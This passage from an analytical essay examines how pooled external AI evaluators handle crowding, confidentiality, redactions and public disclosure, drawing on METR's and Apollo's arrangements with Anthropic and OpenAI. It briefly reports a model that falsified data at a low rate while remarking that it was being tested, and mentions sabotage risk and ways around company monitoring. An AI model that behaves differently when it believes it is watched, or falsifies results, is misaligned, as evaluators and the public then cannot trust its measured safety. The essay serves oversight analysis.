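A bigger drawback is that a score alone can mislead. Apollo discounted GPT-6 Astra's low rate of falsifying data only because it had also read the model's remarks about being in a test. An enclave that released only the rate would have protected OpenAI's secrets but misled the evaluators. The enclave could also release the model's reasoning, but that is the kind of sensitive output METR accidentally put in the wrong database.

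The worked example gives a rough idea of how much these methods could help. If they cut the harm from leaks by 90% and members could still share the whole test suite, the best pool would have ten members and each would gain 5.05, compared with 3.33 in the original pool of three. Those assumptions might be realistic for a pool that only ran automated tests. For embedded evaluation, if half the harm came from documents and conversations that an enclave cannot cover, the best size would rise only to four or five members, and each would gain 4.0.

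Enclaves are best at protecting a model's parameters, which no evaluator could memorise anyway. But a visiting evaluator does remember that a certain training method failed, or that a release is due in March. A pool can only deal with that through rules about people, such as a gap of several months before anyone moves from one member to its rival. If an evaluator spends four months at a developer and must then wait two months before visiting a competitor, the wait makes a third of the evaluator's time unavailable to rival developers, though the evaluator could spend it building tests.

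## What confidentiality hides from members and the public

Confidentiality protects developers from one another, but it also hides how well a pool is working. Buchanan's theory depends on members noticing crowding. If many of them leave, the manager knows that the club admitted too many people. But a developer in a pool can count only the evaluators working on its own site. It can't see how many other developers they serve, or how much time and scrutiny each one gets.

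In the first worked example, a developer that knows the team costs $12 million and pays $0.8 million itself can work out that the pool has fifteen members. If the pool hires more teams, the developer can still use its fee to calculate the number of developers per team, which determines crowding. But METR charges developers nothing for its risk assessments, so they have no bill to work from. METR lists companies it has worked with on its website, but the list doesn't show how much time each one gets. According to METR's *Updates*, the group raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but a developer wouldn't know from this whether its own evaluations would get more staff.

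### Why crowding can look like good news

A member might hope to notice crowding from the results. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a thorough evaluation finds 90% of such flaws while a hurried one finds 30%. (These figures are invented, like those for all the imaginary pools below.) Among 100 models, 20 have a flaw, of which thorough evaluations find 18 and hurried ones find 6.

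| | Thorough | Hurried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports that find nothing | 82% | 94% |
| Chance of a flaw after such a report | 2% | 15% |
| Chance that four reports in a row find nothing | 45% | 78% |

As the pool gets more crowded, its members receive more clean reports, but each one is weaker evidence that a model is safe. A developer evaluated four times a year could easily go a whole year without a finding whether or not the pool is crowded, so it would need several years of results to tell whether crowding had made its evaluations less likely to find problems. By then, its models and the evaluators' tests would both have changed.

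A careless team with plenty of time might also find only 30% of flaws, and its reports would look the same as those of a good but overworked team. A membership cap would help the overworked team but not the careless one. A developer that can't tell them apart might vote for a cap that changes nothing, or replace good evaluators who only needed more time.

Outsiders know even less. METR lists eight reviews and tests of particular companies' models or safeguards between March and early November 2026, six of them at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. The list doesn't show whether Anthropic got three-quarters of the staff time. It also omits the report on four companies, which METR published separately, and any evaluations that METR turned down or that a company abandoned.

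People may also assume that an evaluator has done more than it has. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has become much more thorough since then, but readers still need to know what evaluators examined before treating their involvement as an audit.

### Who decides what the evaluators publish

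Contracts between developers and evaluators determine much of what outsiders can learn. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR's embedded team can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For a separate assessment that METR began two months before the embedded team was announced, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information.

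Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, differ from METR's terms at Anthropic and from those of METR's exercise with four companies.

| Arrangement | What a company can hold back | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it significantly |
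| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
| METR's exercise with four companies | Any non-public information about itself, or its whole participation | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |

Apollo also has a rule for what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings. But it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators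 are best placed to gather, so Apollo's right to report a refusal is important.

METR acknowledged that, in the four-company exercise, it had redacted several interesting details supporting its main claims without telling readers, because it did not think they affected its conclusions enough to mention. METR also showed the companies a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

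Counting redactions would also miss evidence that a company never put in its report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The following month, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the redactions in the public version. A reader learns more from the second review, even though it covers a report with more redactions.

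### Companies that leave without a trace

In the four-company exercise, a company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of any of its non-public information. METR asked for that approval after it had written each company's private report. A company could therefore read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether the public would know that it had taken part.

Suppose six companies join such an exercise, four with good controls and two with poor ones. The two with poor controls read their private reports and leave. The public report then shows that all four remaining companies have good controls, although two of the six examined did not.

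This would also mislead anyone trying to set a cap. An outsider who knew that the evaluators had spent 72 person-weeks, but knew of only four companies, would conclude that each had received 18 person-weeks. If the evaluations seemed just good enough, the outsider would recommend a limit of four companies, although the same staff had served six.

There is no public evidence that a fifth company left METR's exercise, but these terms would have kept its departure secret. However, some of the four companies might have refused to take part if they couldn't leave without public disclosure. A pool could instead name its participants at the start. It could also publish only the number that started, but people would soon guess who had left because the industry has so few developers.

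### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much an evaluator can disclose about its own work without revealing a company's secrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took about 27 person-weeks, more than four times what METR and Redwood spent testing OpenAI's monitoring.

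Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

The main public evidence on whether progress has sped up is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader who has only the index therefore can't rule out that progress has hardly sped up.

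METR had seen much more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The bottlenecks matter because they could stop the acceleration. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

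Even so, the assessment gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's own report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

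METR also disclosed several facts that help readers judge how full the examination was:

- Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations.
- METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so its evidence came from records and interviews.
- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this.
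- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

None of these facts seems likely to help a rival train a better model, and together they give readers much more information about the quality of the evaluation than the word "embedded" does.

### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information from METR's report that could accelerate other AI developers. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the material highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and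 described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this was no reason to withhold the material from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

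Anthropic's argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets because, if fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods for speeding it up could harm everyone. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more. Byrne's proposal would address most of the safety concern, though someone could steal or leak each additional copy.

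Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them as the price of getting the report at all. Mowshowitz also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

### Whether an evaluator's judgment is enough

Anthropic gives evaluators deep access so that they can understand its systems as well as it does. Even if this works, the public will still have to trust the evaluators.

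Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they would not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. She gives three reasons:

- Developers could learn from one another. They find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
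- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees do.
- People could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The third reason is the most relevant to crowding. An overworked or friendly team can produce a reassuring conclusion, but would probably have trouble producing detailed evidence for it. Cotra's first reason conflicts with Anthropic's wish not to help its rivals, at least when the same details would improve both safety and capabilities. It might be safe to share a method for catching rogue agents, but not an estimate of progress in algorithms.

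In September 2026, shortly after developers promised more access, the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which addresses the same problem and, as its title suggests, objects to relying on access alone. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

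Cotra concedes that capacity limits and redactions make complete openness impossible. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but did not include the prompts or code METR used. Openness also takes evaluators' time, because they must write up the evidence, negotiate redactions and describe what they had to leave out. A pool that demands more public evidence can therefore serve fewer developers with the same staff.

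Private judgment seems acceptable only when those who would act on a claim can check it. If evaluators say they found a way around a company's monitoring, the company can reproduce the attack and fix the flaw, even if nobody else sees the details. But if they say that AI has doubled the speed of research, governments may want to act on a claim that only a few people can check. For claims like this, a pool could require developers to release redacted evidence after a fixed delay. A training method worth hiding in 2026 may be of little use to rivals by 2028, though by then the evidence may come too late to affect policy.

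### What a pool could publish

A pool could publish much more about the conditions of its evaluations without publishing what evaluators found.

| Figure | What it would help to show | What it might give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-weeks spent on each evaluation | Whether members are getting less time | An incident at a developer that suddenly gets more |
| Average wait for an evaluation | Whether demand is close to capacity | A coming release |
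| Requests declined for lack of staff | How much demand the pool can't meet | Which developer asked |
| Access that developers refused | Whether more staff time would help | The existence of a secret project |

Publishing quarterly averages would hide most individual events, and delaying publication by a few months would make the figures less useful to rivals. Refused access is harder to describe. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect, though it could still name broad categories, as it did in its table.

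The pool should count requests that evaluators decline separately from those that developers decline, because a membership cap can only help with the first. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The public learned of this through the press. If a pool counted such a refusal as a missed evaluation, the refusal would look like evidence of crowding.

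Individual evaluators may be reluctant to publish these figures. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A rule requiring every member to publish them would make publishing easier, because an evaluator that reported a refusal would be following the rule and not singling out one company.

A pool could learn a good deal from staff time alone. If METR's roughly 25 technical staff each worked 46 weeks a year and spent half their time on evaluations, they would have 575 person-weeks for evaluations. They could complete about 21 assessments as large as the one at Anthropic, enough to examine ten developers twice a year. With the same time, they could keep permanent teams of six at only two developers. A pool that limits membership therefore has to specify what kind of evaluation members will get.

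The best pool size depends on how much quality falls as the pool grows, which staff time doesn't show. A pool could measure this by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the work, as engineering colleges did in the Gujarat pollution trial. Suppose the evaluators divide 72 person-weeks equally among the developers, each developer has one serious flaw to find, and the repeat tests give the following results.

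| Members | Person-weeks each | Flaws missed | Flaws found in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 12 | 10% | 5.4 |
| 9 | 8 | 25% | 6.75 |
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 6.0 |

Each developer gets the best evaluation in the pool of six, but the evaluators find the most flaws in total with nine members. With twelve, they examine more companies but find fewer flaws. A pool could publish a table like this without revealing the flaws themselves, and could use it to set a cap on membership.

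In practice the numbers would be much rougher. With so few developers, a pool might need years to collect enough repeat tests, and some flaws matter far more than others. The second evaluator might also miss the same flaws as the first, especially if the developer had refused both the same records. The repeat tests would then make the evaluations look better than they were, and the cap would probably be too high.
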